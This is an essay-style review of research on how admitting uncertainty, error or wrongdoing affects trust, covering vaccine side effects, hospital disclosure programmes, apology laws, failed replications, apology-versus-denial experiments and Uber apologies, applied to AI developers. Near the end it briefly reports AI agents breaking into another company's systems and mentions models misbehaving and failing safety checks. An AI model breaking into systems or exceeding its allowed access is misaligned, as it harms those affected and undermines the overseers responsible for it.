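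People could react much worse to an AI developer's admission of uncertainty than the experiments suggest, because Amodei's company builds and sells the thing it says it doesn't understand. The climate scientists and statisticians in the experiments were uncertain about the sea and unemployment, which they hadn't created. People may excuse ignorance about nature but see ignorance about one's own product as incompetence or recklessness. Altman's remark that nobody fully understands the consequences of AI is safer in this respect because it concerns the future of a whole society, and people seem to accept that such forecasts are uncertain.

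Amodei also estimates in his essay that Anthropic had found perhaps 3% of the features in a model and that a reliable way of examining models might be five to ten years away. These estimates show readers roughly how large the gap in understanding is, but people who see only the famous sentence miss them. Researchers could test whether the estimates affect trust by giving some people the sentence alone, some the sentence with the estimates, and some neither, then asking separately how much they trust the model, the company and the company's next safety claim.

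The estimates might protect trust, but they would be calibrated only if the evidence supported them. The 3% depends on a guess about how many features a model contains, and nobody has counted them. If a developer learned from these experiments to give a range with every admission, even without data, it would sound more competent than one that honestly said it had no idea, and readers would trust it more because it had hidden how little it knew.

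## Admitting harm and failure in medicine and science

Health authorities that describe a vaccine's side effects, hospitals that tell a patient about a surgical mistake, and psychologists who disown an old study are all giving bad news about their own work or something they want people to use. They have more to lose than a statistician who gives a range for unemployment, because the statistician isn't admitting to any fault. AI developers who report that a safeguard failed are in much the same position as the health authorities, hospitals and psychologists.

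### Vaccine side effects

Health authorities want people to get vaccinated, which gives them a reason to say little about a vaccine's drawbacks. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) examines how this can hurt the authorities, using experiments on more than 13,000 people, about half American and half Danish. Some participants read vague, reassuring messages about a vaccine, while others read transparent messages that disclosed either its good features or its bad ones.

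Disclosing the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to accept it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make people more willing to accept it, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

Michael Bang Petersen, the political scientist who led the research, calls the hesitancy that follows frank disclosure "reason-based" in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*. People have learned of a real drawback, and the authorities can still explain why the vaccine is worth having. This is close to what warranted trust requires, because when an authority discloses a side effect, people have reason both to be warier of the vaccine and to believe the authority next time.

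The gain in trust is relative to vague reassurance, so some of it may arise because vagueness reduces trust. Petersen also says that openness "ensures long-term trust", but answers to a survey about one message can't show how long the effect lasts. *Transparency Is Necessary but Not Sufficient to Reduce Skepticism* (Petersen, 2021) reports an earlier experiment with over 6,800 Americans and Danes, in which transparency did little to reduce scepticism about a vaccine unless it disclosed that the vaccine was highly safe and effective. Petersen suspected that sceptics distrusted the authorities so deeply that the phrasing mattered little to them.

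People sometimes read an American experiment as evidence against openness. The United States keeps a public database of suspected vaccine reactions, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System. Anyone can send it a report for any reason, so a report doesn't establish that the vaccine caused the harm. *Can the vaccine adverse event reporting system be used* (Scherer, Shaffer and colleagues, 2016) tested whether showing people these reports would increase their trust in the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency.

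The Communication Initiative's *Can the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Be Used* describes a study in which all 1,259 participants read the CDC's standard two-page leaflet on the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine. One group read only the leaflet. A second group also learned that, out of about 10 million vaccinations in 2013, people had reported 24 cases of disability and 7 possible deaths. A third group got the same figures and then read the detailed report on each case. The share who would have a 12-year-old vaccinated was 73% with the leaflet alone, 78% with the figures, and 61% with the case reports. Trust in the CDC also rose slightly with the figures and fell with the case reports.

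The figures alone did more good than harm, as in Petersen's experiments, but here acceptance rose as well. Acceptance probably rose because the news was good. Thirty-one reports in 10 million vaccinations, or about three per million, may be fewer than people had feared, whereas Petersen's negative messages described features that put people off.

The effect of the case reports is harder to explain, because most people who read them didn't blame the vaccine. The most common answer, given by 40.5%, was that the vaccine had caused none of the seven deaths, and only 2.2% thought it had caused all of them. The effect didn't depend on people's existing views, which counts against one explanation Scherer's team considered, that people had interpreted the reports to suit those views. The team thought the stories might have made the harm more vivid, or the medical jargon might have left people less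 sure of their decision. If vividness was the cause, much of the lost trust was unwarranted, because people were reacting to harms they didn't attribute to the vaccine.

This is a problem for the Royal Society's idea of intelligent openness, which requires enough detail for outsiders to assess a claim. In AI, the equivalent of a case report is a transcript of a model misbehaving, and experts need to see it. But a casual reader may find one alarming transcript more persuasive than a low failure rate. A developer could present the rate first and make the transcripts available to anyone who wants them, which is roughly what Scherer's second group experienced.

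The context given with a number also affects how people respond to it. *Effects of side-effect risk framing strategies on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* reports a trial with 8,998 people in Britain and the United States. Writing "very low risk" beside the rate of a side effect raised willingness to be vaccinated by 3 percentage points, and comparing the rate with the risk of dying in a motor accident raised it by 2.4 points. Both methods require a reliable rate, but the comparison helps readers judge the size of the risk for themselves, while with the label they have to accept the authority's judgement.

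Authorities can also express more doubt than the evidence supports. The CDC's website used to say that vaccines do not cause autism. In 2025 the agency changed it to say that studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism, although a large body of research had found no link. In an experiment reported in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines* (2026), a team led by the psychologist Robert Böhm showed 2,989 American adults the old text, the new text or neither. CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that those who read the new text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to be vaccinated and trusted the CDC less, regardless of their politics.

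The experiment can't separate the effect of stating uncertainty on trust from the effect of an accusation of misconduct. The new text also included the sentence "Studies supporting a link have been ignored by health authorities," which accuses the CDC too, since it is a health authority. The researchers don't oppose openness about uncertainty. In University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026), they say that it should be calibrated to the evidence. An AI company that exaggerated its ignorance to sound humble would fail that test, as the revised website did.

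### Hospitals that disclose, apologise and pay

Patients want to know about medical errors. *A closer look at the role of apology in error disclosure* describes a survey of about 1,500 members of American health plans, in which 98.8% wanted to be told of an error as soon as staff discovered it. Hospitals have often kept quiet, partly because they fear that admitting an error will lead to a lawsuit. According to *The power and pain of words*, policies in the United States did not support disclosure until 2001, when the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, began to require it.

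Some hospitals have gone further by adopting communication-and-resolution programmes. Staff report a harmful event early, and the hospital tells the patient what it knows and investigates. It then explains what it found and what it will do to prevent a repeat. If the hospital was at fault, it apologises and offers money without waiting for the patient to sue.

The best-known programme began at the University of Michigan Health System in July 2001. Until then the hospital had typically handed claims to defence lawyers. Under the new policy it admitted fault and offered compensation when its own investigation found an error. Otherwise it explained its conclusion and, if necessary, fought the claim hard.

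*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared 1,131 claims from 1995 to 2007, before and after the program began. New claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month for every 100,000 patient visits and discharges, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical claim took 0.95 years to resolve, down from 1.36. Liability costs, as a share of the hospital's revenue, fell by 59%. Claims that never became lawsuits didn't increase, so patients were not simply making informal claims instead of suing.

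These results show that a hospital can admit its errors without being overwhelmed by lawsuits, but they don't establish that the admissions caused the fall. The study compared the hospital before and after the programme began, with no comparison hospital to show what would have happened without it. A 1994 Michigan law had capped some damages, and malpractice claims were falling across the state in the later years of the study. The hospital also made other changes at the same time. It linked its investigations to efforts to make care safer, so there may have been fewer injuries to claim for, and it refused to settle claims that it considered a nuisance.

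Two facts make coincidence less likely. The claims rate had been flat for six years and began to fall only after July 2001. The hospital's actuaries had also expected it to stay flat until 2008, but it ended up more than 25% lower. This is decent evidence that something at the hospital lowered the rate, but it doesn't show that candour was the cause.

In Massachusetts, *Effects Of A Communication-And-Resolution Program On Hospitals' Malpractice Claims And Costs* (Kachalia, Sands and colleagues, 2018) found that trends in new claims and legal defence costs improved at some hospitals that adopted a programme, and that liability trends worsened at none. Most other outcomes did not change significantly. The researchers matched four hospitals that had a programme with similar ones that did not, according to a summary on AHRQ PSNet, a US government patient-safety website. Matching removes the effect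 of anything that happened across the state, such as a new law, but it can't remove every difference between hospitals, since those that volunteer for such a programme may have better managers. The benefits were smaller than in Michigan, which suggests that part of Michigan's large improvement had other causes.

*Outcomes In Two Massachusetts Hospital Systems Give Reason For Optimism* (Mello, Kachalia and colleagues, 2017), an earlier report on the Massachusetts programme, shows that disclosure rarely led to payment. Of the 989 events that hospitals reviewed from 2013 to 2015, 91% didn't meet the programme's criteria for compensation, and only 5% led to a claim or lawsuit. The median payment was $75,000. Stanford Health Policy's *In patient injury cases, revealing facts & offering apology* compares this with about $225,000 for patients nationwide who won malpractice lawsuits. That comparison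 makes the programme look better than it should, because people with minor injuries seldom take a case to court.

These studies all counted claims and costs, and none measured trust. A patient may decline to sue because the hospital has won their trust or already paid them, or because they can't face a lawsuit. At Michigan, paid claims fell from 53.2 to 31.7 a year. Kachalia and colleagues acknowledged that this drop might worry people who suspect the hospital wasn't disclosing every error. They also suggested, more hopefully, that patients and their lawyers had started to believe the hospital when it denied making a mistake.

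To see why they might, suppose that 100 patients suffer unexpected harm, half of them because of errors. If a hospital denies error in every case, 50 of its 100 denials are false, and patients learn nothing from its denials. If another hospital admits 45 of the 50 errors, it issues only 55 denials, of which 5 are false, so a patient who hears a denial can be about 91% confident that it is true. Admitting errors in some cases therefore makes denials in others more credible, provided that patients have some way of learning how many errors the hospital failed to admit.

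### Apology laws

Most American states have tried to encourage candour by stopping patients from using a doctor's apology as evidence in court. Legislators hoped doctors would apologise more and patients would then sue less. Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Kip Viscusi tested this in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), using eight years of records from a malpractice insurer that covered most of the country's doctors in one specialty. Because states passed their laws at different times, the researchers could compare doctors who had the protection with doctors who didn't.

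The laws did not reduce doctors' legal risk. Surgeons saw no substantial change, while doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery became more likely to face a lawsuit and paid more on average to resolve a claim. One explanation is that an apology can alert a patient to an error they would never have noticed. The patient can't quote the apology in court but can look for other evidence. Surgical patients more often know already that something has gone wrong.

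The study measured the effect of the laws, not of individual apologies, since an insurer's records don't show who apologised. It is still a useful contrast with Michigan, because an apology law changes what a doctor can safely say but doesn't require anyone to investigate, explain or pay. *Patient characteristics of, and remedial interventions for, complaints and medico-legal claims*, a review of research on how to reduce complaints against doctors, puts apology laws in the same category as communication-and-resolution programmes. Grouping them hides the difference that matters most here, because the evidence is fairly favourable for the programmes and unfavourable for the laws.

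### Whether disclosure makes care safer

A hospital that investigates its errors to explain them might also learn how to avoid them, in which case candour would make it more trustworthy as well as more trusted. In *Communication and resolution programs expose hard-to-hear truths*, Hickson, Boothman and colleagues (2025) argue that these investigations uncover dangers that a legal defence would leave hidden, because they focus on safety and don't have to wait for a lawsuit. Richard Boothman, a co-author of the Michigan study, has a consulting firm and so may have an interest in the programmes' reputation. Experts quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Study: Communication-and-resolution programs can cut liability claims* said that nobody had yet shown a direct link between the programmes and safer care.

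Michigan's records do show more openness inside the hospital. Staff and others reported 2,660 incidents to its risk managers in the 2001 financial year and 15,650 in 2008. The hospital is unlikely to have become six times as dangerous, particularly as any concern could count as an incident. But reports were already increasing before the programme began, from 360 in 1998, so disclosure to patients can't explain the whole increase. If an AI company reported a similar rise in incidents, the count alone wouldn't show whether its models were behaving worse or its staff were looking harder.

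Even good policies have not made disclosure routine. In *Responding to harm with compassion, accountability, and transparency*, Benjamin and Gallagher (2026) write that 25 years of effort have shown how hard it is to disclose harm reliably. Most harm comes from failures of a whole system, so no one person clearly has something to confess. People also naturally play down what went wrong and hope it will pass without consequences.

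### Failed replications in psychology

In the 2010s psychologists found that many of their field's published results didn't hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments. In the most famous project, independent teams repeated 100 studies and judged only 39% of the repeats successful. Adding 207 later attempts raised the figure to 64%, according to *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes*. Psychologists responded with reforms such as publishing their data and registering their plans before starting a study. The episode resembles the AI industry's position in that an entire field had to admit its usual methods were less reliable than outsiders supposed.

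Tobias Wingen, Jana Berkessel and Birte Englich found in 2020 that people trusted psychology less when they heard that few of its findings replicated. Explaining why the failures had happened, or describing the field's new transparency, had no effect on trust. Farid Anvari and Daniël Lakens found lower trust among people who had also learned of the reforms proposed in response. These readers may have been surprised that scientists weren't already doing these things, or may have thought the reforms too weak. The text about reforms also opened with the failures, which could have affected how people read the rest.

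The initial loss of trust is largely warranted. If more than half of a sample of findings fail to replicate, people should rely less on the next finding they read about. The reforms should have restored trust only if they work, and a description of them can't prove that.

Individual researchers do better than the field. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), in *No harm in being self-corrective*, had 702 German speakers across two studies read invented interviews with psychologists. In the second study, one researcher discussed an old finding of his. He said either that he now had some doubts and considered it preliminary, or that he had no doubts and considered it definite, or he didn't comment on its reliability. In a separate interview, another researcher discussed the reforms and said he would adopt them, wouldn't adopt them, or was undecided. Participants rated the researchers from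 1 to 6.

| What the researcher said | Expertise | Integrity and good will | Credibility of future work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has no doubts about the old finding | 4.56 | 4.23 | 3.63 |
| No comment on its reliability | 5.10 | 4.79 | 4.24 |
| Has some doubts about it | 5.14 | 5.00 | 4.28 |
| Will not adopt reforms | 4.83 | 4.03 | 3.46 |
| Undecided | 4.86 | 4.38 | 3.76 |
| Will adopt reforms | 5.22 | 4.98 | 4.31 |

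The researcher who expressed doubts was not rated significantly higher than the one who made no comment, although the paper's subtitle says that self-criticism increases trustworthiness. The researcher clearly lost trust when he insisted he was right. This matches Petersen's finding that vague reassurance backfires, and the lack of a significant gain from self-criticism matches the experiments on statistics.

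Self-criticism may do more damage when it reveals carelessness. Altenmüller and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a science blogger admitted to having overstated some results. Readers thought the blogger more honest but less expert. In the first of their own studies, a researcher said he doubted his finding because of what he had since learned about methods, and his rating for expertise didn't fall. Doubting a finding because of new knowledge suggests progress, whereas carelessness may recur. An AI developer could claim to have learned from almost any failure, so readers need evidence that it has.

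Promising reform had a much larger effect than self-criticism did. Despite the apparent contradiction, this can be consistent with Anvari and Lakens's result because the comparisons were different. Everyone in the reform interviews heard about the reforms, and only the researcher's own attitude to them varied, whereas Anvari and Lakens compared people who had heard about reforms with people who hadn't. News of the reforms can therefore make a field look worse, even if a researcher who signs up looks better than one who refuses once people know about them. Similarly, if one AI company announced that outsiders would check all its safety tests, it might gain trust while people wondered why nobody had been checking before.

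In the first study, a researcher who promised to adopt "some" reforms gained as much trust as one who promised "many", although participants had no evidence that either would keep his word. If people trust a speaker just for making a promise, regardless of its size or credibility, an untrustworthy speaker can easily earn their trust.

The participants were also unusually attentive. The team recruited them through mailing lists and social networks, and left 184 of the 521 people who completed the first study out of the analysis, including 105 who had misunderstood whether the researcher criticised himself or supported reform. Ordinary readers of a news story about an AI company may misunderstand an admission just as often, but their views still count towards public opinion.

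### How far the findings apply to AI developers

Michigan's programme depended on knowing whom the hospital had harmed. Some AI failures also have an identifiable victim. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI could explain itself and make amends to Hugging Face, which had its own records. But a developer that discovers one of its safety tests never worked has nobody in particular to apologise to. Millions of people may have relied on the result without suffering an injury they could point to. They can't accept or reject an explanation as a patient can, so the developer has to address the public at large, which no hospital study tested.

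The hospital could also say when it was not at fault, because doctors broadly agree on what competent care looks like. A patient who disputed the hospital's conclusion could hire a lawyer, find another doctor to review the records and go to court. AI developers have no such settled standard. If a developer says it couldn't have foreseen a break-in by its model, outsiders have little accepted practice to judge that claim against. A developer could partly make up for this by publishing in advance what its monitoring should catch and how quickly, and then reporting each failure against that standard. It would still be judging its own performance, but it couldn't choose the standard after seeing the result.

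Compensation may be the most important difference. Michigan disclosed errors and offered to pay for them, and Kachalia and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to hospitals that disclose without paying. An AI company that publishes a frank incident report and pays nobody is doing something the Michigan study didn't test, and the record of apology laws isn't encouraging. Payment also makes an admission more believable because it costs the company money, but that cost gives a company that fears liability a reason to keep quiet.

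The vaccine experiments also differ in that the CDC recommends vaccines but doesn't make or sell them, so it can be frank about side effects without criticising its own product. An AI developer is in the manufacturer's position, and people may give it less credit for candour or suspect that there is worse to come. It also rarely has a denominator like Scherer's 10 million vaccinations. A company may know that it detected four serious incidents, but if it doesn't know how many it missed, or how many opportunities its models had to misbehave, it can't honestly offer a rate like the one that reassured her participants.

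The finding that denying doubt damages trust is the most likely to apply to AI, because it appeared among Americans and Danes reading about vaccines and Germans reading about psychology. It does not depend on there being a victim, a standard or a payment. AI developers will find it harder to copy Michigan's apparent success in getting people to believe its denials. Patients and their lawyers could contest what the hospital told them, whereas people who hear an AI developer deny a problem usually have no records of their own to check.

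## Apology, denial and disclosing first

When a developer admits a failure, people can see it as a failure of competence or of integrity. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) argue in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* that the best way to win back trust depends on which kind of failure people think it was.

### Why a lie counts for more than a mistake

Most people assume that a skilled person sometimes performs badly, perhaps through lack of effort, but that an unskilled person can't perform brilliantly. They therefore treat one success as good evidence of competence and one failure as only weak evidence against it. The reverse is true of honesty, because people expect an honest person never to cheat, while a dishonest person often behaves honestly when someone is watching or there is nothing to gain by cheating. People see someone who steals from an employer once as an embezzler, no matter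 how many years of honest bookkeeping follow.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference can be. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 10% chance that an accountant is incompetent and a 10% chance that she is dishonest. In a given year, an incompetent accountant has a 20% chance of making a serious error, and a competent one has a 5% chance. After one error, the chance that she is incompetent rises to 31% (0.1 × 0.2 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.05)). A dishonest accountant has the same 20% yearly chance of falsifying a tax return, but an honest one has only a 0.1% chance. After one falsified return, the chance that she is dishonest rises to 96%.

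Kim and colleagues define an apology as a statement that accepts responsibility and expresses regret, and a denial as a statement that the accusation is false. An apology is a confession, but it also signals that the speaker means to do better. It should help after a competence failure, because the confession does little damage and people can believe the speaker will improve. After an integrity failure, the confession is very damaging, and a promise to improve is not very convincing because dishonest people make promises too. A denial offers no improvement, but it leaves open the possibility that the speaker is innocent, which matters much more when the accusation is about honesty.

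### The accountant's tax return

To test this, the researchers showed 200 students on business courses a filmed job interview and asked them to act as the manager hiring a senior tax accountant. The recruiter tells the applicant that, according to people at her old firm, she filed a return that understated a client's capital gains. In one version they blame her poor knowledge of the tax code, and in the other they say she did it on purpose. The applicant either takes responsibility, apologises and says it won't happen again, or denies the accusation and blames office politics.

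A second experiment, with 444 students, used the same films but added a ruling from the state accountancy board, which found her either guilty or innocent. The table gives average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 7, for her integrity and for how likely the students were to hire her.

| Accusation | Response | Integrity, no ruling | Integrity, ruled guilty | Hiring, no ruling | Hiring, ruled guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
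| Did not know the tax code | Apology | 5.32 | 4.60 | 4.56 | 4.21 |
| | Denial | 4.27 | 2.62 | 4.22 | 2.85 |
| Understated the gains on purpose | Apology | 2.73 | 2.63 | 3.57 | 4.07 |
| | Denial | 4.39 | 2.72 | 4.45 | 2.82 |

Without a ruling, apologising was better after the accusation of ignorance and denying was better after the accusation of fraud, as the theory predicts. The theory also predicts that apologising for ignorance makes people expect better work in future, but ratings of the applicant's competence were almost the same whether she apologised (4.56) or denied the accusation (4.46). The apology raised her integrity rating instead. If this applies to AI, a developer that apologises for a faulty safeguard may persuade people that it is honest without persuading them that its next safeguard will work.

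After the board found her guilty, an applicant who had denied not knowing the tax code scored 2.62 for integrity, as low as an applicant who admitted to fraud. By lying about a competence failure, she had added an integrity failure. An applicant who lied about fraud was rated no lower for integrity than one who admitted it, presumably because the fraud already made her look dishonest. But students were much less likely to hire the applicant who had lied about the fraud (2.82) than the one who had confessed to it (4.07), so Kim and colleagues somewhat overstate their worry, based on the integrity ratings, that people give wrongdoers too little reason to confess.

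Together, the two experiments allow another rough calculation about discovery. For a guilty applicant accused of fraud, denial raises the hiring score by 0.88 if nobody proves her guilt and lowers it by 1.25 if somebody does. Denial therefore gives the higher expected score if the chance of proof is below about 41% (0.88 ÷ (0.88 + 1.25)). For an applicant who didn't know the tax code, an apology scores higher whether or not anyone proves it.

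These numbers come from students judging a stranger they had watched for about ten minutes. The board's ruling used the word "malfeasance" even when the accusation was ignorance, which may have made an honest mistake sound like misconduct. Both responses recovered some trust, but ratings generally stayed below those from a separate group of students who rated the applicant before hearing any accusation.

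### Refusing to comment, and talking it over

Companies under suspicion often say nothing, sometimes on legal advice. *Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) compared a refusal to comment with an apology and a denial. In one of its two experiments, 241 students in Singapore watched news reports about the chief executive of an invented technology company. He asked his staff to accept a 10% pay cut and promised to take a similar cut himself. A newspaper then reported that he had received the money after all, because his contract didn't allow the company to take it back. In one version he had known this when he made the promise, and in the other he hadn't.

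When he hadn't known, students rated his integrity at 4.70 out of 7 if he apologised, 3.99 if he denied having received the money, and 3.60 if he said legal issues prevented him from confirming or denying it. When he had known, the scores were 2.27, 2.81 and 2.49, and students were as willing to rely on him after a refusal to comment as after a denial. Refusing to comment therefore hurt him when the accusation concerned competence, but was not clearly worse than denial when it concerned integrity. In an earlier experiment with 102 American graduate students, who watched the accountant's interview, however, refusing to comment on an accusation of fraud led to lower ratings than denying it, on both integrity and hiring.

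Students in Singapore thought the chief executive's refusal to comment was fairly legitimate, but it still led them to trust the executive less than the better of the other two responses did. Ferrin and colleagues explain this with Spinoza's idea that people believe a claim as soon as they understand it, and reject it only afterwards, if they have a reason and make the effort. Psychologists have since found evidence for this idea. Someone who refuses to comment gives people no reason to stop believing the accusation.

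People also usually hear about a company's failure when they are with others, and discussing it seems to make them harsher. In *Repairing Trust with Individuals vs. Groups*, Kim, Cooper and colleagues (2012) had students judge the accountant both alone and in groups of three to six, and analysed 142 groups. Groups whose members hadn't yet judged her individually rated her likelihood of being hired at 4.13, compared with 4.78 for individuals who hadn't yet discussed her. Groups were harsher mainly when she gave the wrong response for the type of accusation, such as an apology for fraud, and were not detectably harsher when she gave the right one. Group members seemed to change their minds because of the arguments they heard rather than pressure to conform, and they stayed harsh when they later judged her alone. An ill-chosen statement from an AI company could therefore do more damage once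 people have discussed it than a survey of isolated readers would suggest.

A person can apologise and still blame something else. *Verbal or Written?* (2022) reports that Kim's team found in a 2006 experiment that taking all the blame worked better after a competence failure, while blaming outside factors worked better after an integrity failure. A developer that says "the model behaved in a way we did not expect" is partly blaming the model. But the developer built the model, so people may not accept it as an outside factor.

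### When the accused is a company

Most of these experiments were about individuals. In *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt*, Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis (2017) tested whether the advantage of denial extends to companies. They gave 282 students in Sweden newspaper articles about an invented energy company whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials. In the weak-evidence version, the investigation was still under way and the officials denied taking money. In the strong-evidence version, a hidden camera had filmed an Indian official accepting a bribe from one of the executives. The company then either apologised or called the allegations groundless.

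With weak evidence, students rated the company's integrity at 3.59 out of 7 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. The researchers expected the film to reverse this, but students still rated integrity higher after a denial (3.16 against 2.43). The paper's title is a little too strong, because denial clearly made students more willing to rely on the company only when the evidence was weak (3.14 against 2.42). When the evidence was strong, the difference was small (2.61 against 2.46) and could have been due to chance.

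Earlier research on corporate crises had mostly favoured apologies. Fuoli and colleagues point out that those studies tended to use accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products, which are closer to competence failures and hard for a company to deny. Some of the apologies also included an offer of compensation. The Swedish students were judging alleged bribery. They rated even the strong evidence at only 4.84 out of 7, so many may have thought the company could still be innocent. They also lived in a country with little corruption and high trust in the courts, which might have made a Swedish company's denial easier to believe.

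Another experiment, with 368 people, suggests why an apology can either raise or lower trust after an ethical failure. People found an organisation that apologised more credible than one that made an excuse or refused to accept blame, which increased their trust. But they also held it more responsible for what had happened, which reduced their trust. This is compatible with the Swedish result if the larger effect depends on how sure people already are that the organisation is guilty. An apology removes any doubt about guilt, but people who were already sure learn little from it, so for them the gain in credibility should matter more.

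A denial can win trust that a company doesn't deserve, because a guilty company can issue the same denial as an innocent one. As with hospitals, denials are more credible when those at fault usually confess. If guilty companies learn that denial works, more of them will try it, and honest companies will lose their best defence. Fuoli and colleagues recognise that guilty companies could exploit their finding, and insist that companies should never lie. They measured only first reactions, before an investigation could prove the denial false.

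### Apologies to Uber riders

Halperin, Ho and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies*, studied real customers, who have something to lose if they trust a company wrongly, unlike students rating an invented one. Their experiment involved 1.5 million people in the United States whose Uber rides had taken longer than the app had estimated. Those who received no apology later spent 5 to 10% less with Uber than they otherwise would have. The researchers varied whether riders received an apology by email and whether it came with a $5 coupon.

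After a bad ride, an apology alone had little effect and sometimes made things worse. An apology with a coupon increased riders' later spending, even after subtracting the cost of the coupon, and the benefit was still detectable three months later. A coupon also had a larger effect right after a bad ride than at a random time, so riders weren't simply responding to a discount.

The researchers argue that an apology persuades people only if good firms are more willing to make it than bad ones, which requires it to cost something. Suppose that a $5 coupon makes a rider 8 percentage points more likely to stay. If a rider who stays is worth $100 in future profit to a reliable firm, the coupon earns that firm $8 on average, which is more than the $5 it costs. An unreliable firm will probably lose the rider later anyway, when she learns how bad it is, so her staying might be worth only $40 and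 the coupon would earn $3.20. Only the reliable firm gains by sending it. An apology email without a coupon costs either firm almost nothing, so both would send one and the rider couldn't use it to tell them apart.

Some riders had a second or third late ride and received another apology each time. Repeated apologies left Uber worse off than fewer would have, particularly when they included a promise to do better. Halperin and colleagues think riders who receive such a promise hold the company to a higher standard and punish it more for failing again. An AI developer risks the same reaction if it announces after every incident that it has fixed its safeguards.

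Promises can help rebuild trust if the speaker keeps them. Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow showed this in 2006 with a game in which people repeatedly decided whether to entrust money to a partner. After a partner had behaved badly, a run of good behaviour could restore trust, and a promise to change sped up the recovery. But if the partner had also deceived the player, trust never fully recovered, even with an apology, a promise and consistently good behaviour.

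The Uber experiment is large and measures what people did, but spending is an imperfect measure of trust because a rider who distrusts Uber may have no other way home. A late ride is also a small failure, and riders can easily see whether the next one is on time, whereas users of an AI model can't see whether its developer's monitoring has improved. Three of the researchers worked for Uber at the time, but under their contract the company did not review the paper.

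### Telling people first

All these responses come after a customer has noticed the failure or somebody has made an accusation. A company can also disclose its own failure to the public before anyone else does, which researchers call "stealing thunder". Unlike an apology, this doesn't require expressing regret. *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder* (Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues, 2024) summarises three decades of research in law, marketing and psychology, which has found that people judge wrongdoers more favourably when they reveal the wrongdoing themselves than when a third party does. One reason is that wrongdoers seem more credible when they disclose it. Another may be that information seems less important when it is easy to get.

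Earlier work suggested that confessions do more good when they give specific details of the wrongdoing. But early in a crisis, an organisation may not know the details, and anything it says might turn out to be wrong. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues tested whether it can explain the confession itself instead. In their main experiment, 201 Canadian students read about an invented politician who opposed corruption but whose team had taken money from a banned donor. Either an oversight committee or the politician revealed this. In some versions of his confession, he explained that he didn't want to break the public's trust. In others, he explained that his team had discovered the donation through an extensive investigation. Across this and five similar experiments, both kinds of explanation made the confessor seem more trustworthy and credible, but not more expert.

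An organisation could easily invent such an explanation. A politician who confessed because a journalist was about to publish the story could still say he did it out of conscience, and the students could not check. To justify their extra trust, they would need to know when he found out about the donation and whether anyone else was about to reveal it.

People are also less impressed if they see the confession as a tactic. Lee (2016), in *Weathering the crisis*, found that disclosing first worked better when people didn't realize the company was trying to persuade them, and when they already felt attached to the brand, but that it didn't change how serious they thought the crisis was. Many Americans suspect AI companies' motives, so American AI companies might gain less from disclosing first than the average company. The effect may also vary between countries. Zhou and Shin reached this conclusion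 in *Does Stealing Thunder Always Work?* by comparing six pairs of cases from Western and non-Western cultures, although real crises differ in many ways besides culture.

### "We released a model we do not fully understand"

When a developer says it does not fully understand its models, listeners could take this as a competence failure, since nobody else fully understands such models either and research might close the gap. But they could also see an integrity failure if they conclude that the developer knew about the gap and released the model anyway, exposing people to risks they had never agreed to.

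"We released a model we do not fully understand" is easy to interpret as an admission of dishonesty, because listeners will probably assume that the developer knew this when it released the model. In the experiments on the accountant and the chief executive, the difference between dishonesty and incompetence was whether the person knew the truth at the time. The dishonest accountant knew the return was wrong, and the dishonest chief executive knew he would get his money. "We released a model and later found that we had misunderstood it" would sound more like incompetence, as with the accountant who didn't know the tax code.

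The experiments make different predictions for the two interpretations.

| Experiment | If people hear a lack of knowledge | If people hear a choice to take risks |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, accountant | Expressing regret and promising to improve should help | Expressing regret confirms the fault; a denial keeps more trust unless someone disproves it |
| Ferrin and colleagues, chief executive | Refusing to discuss the problem should cost trust | Refusing to discuss it should do about as well as denying it |
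| Kim and colleagues, groups | Discussion should not make people much harsher after an apology | Discussion should make them harsher after an apology |
| Fuoli and colleagues, bribery | Not tested | A firm denial of recklessness should do better at first |
| Halperin and colleagues, late rides | Words alone should do little; a costly remedy should do more | Not tested |

The research on disclosing first gives more reason for hope. The politician's fault was incompetence in half of the versions and dishonesty in the other half, so a developer that explains why it chose to speak might seem more honest whether people see its fault as incompetence or dishonesty. The explanation probably wouldn't make the developer seem to understand its models any better.

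The sentence also isn't an apology as Kim and colleagues define one. The developer accepts responsibility but doesn't express regret or say what it will do differently, so it leaves out the part that should help after a competence failure. Amodei partly supplies this in his essay by following his admission with a plan for research.

In the experiments, the researchers told participants whether to think of ignorance or dishonesty. The public gets no such instruction and may suspect dishonesty even when the accusation is only of ignorance. When Kim and colleagues stopped the film just after the recruiter said the accountant didn't know the tax code, ratings of the accountant's integrity fell from 5.32 to 3.51. The researchers thought viewers might have expected worse accusations to follow. Since few Americans think AI companies are upfront about risks, many listeners would probably assume the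 company had chosen to take risks.

Whether a developer is reckless to release a model it can't explain depends on what it did before the release. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, which wasn't reckless because they could see what it did to patients. An AI developer could similarly argue that it tested what its model does, even though it can't explain how. This defence has some merit, but it is weaker for AI because developers also say that their tests are becoming less reliable.

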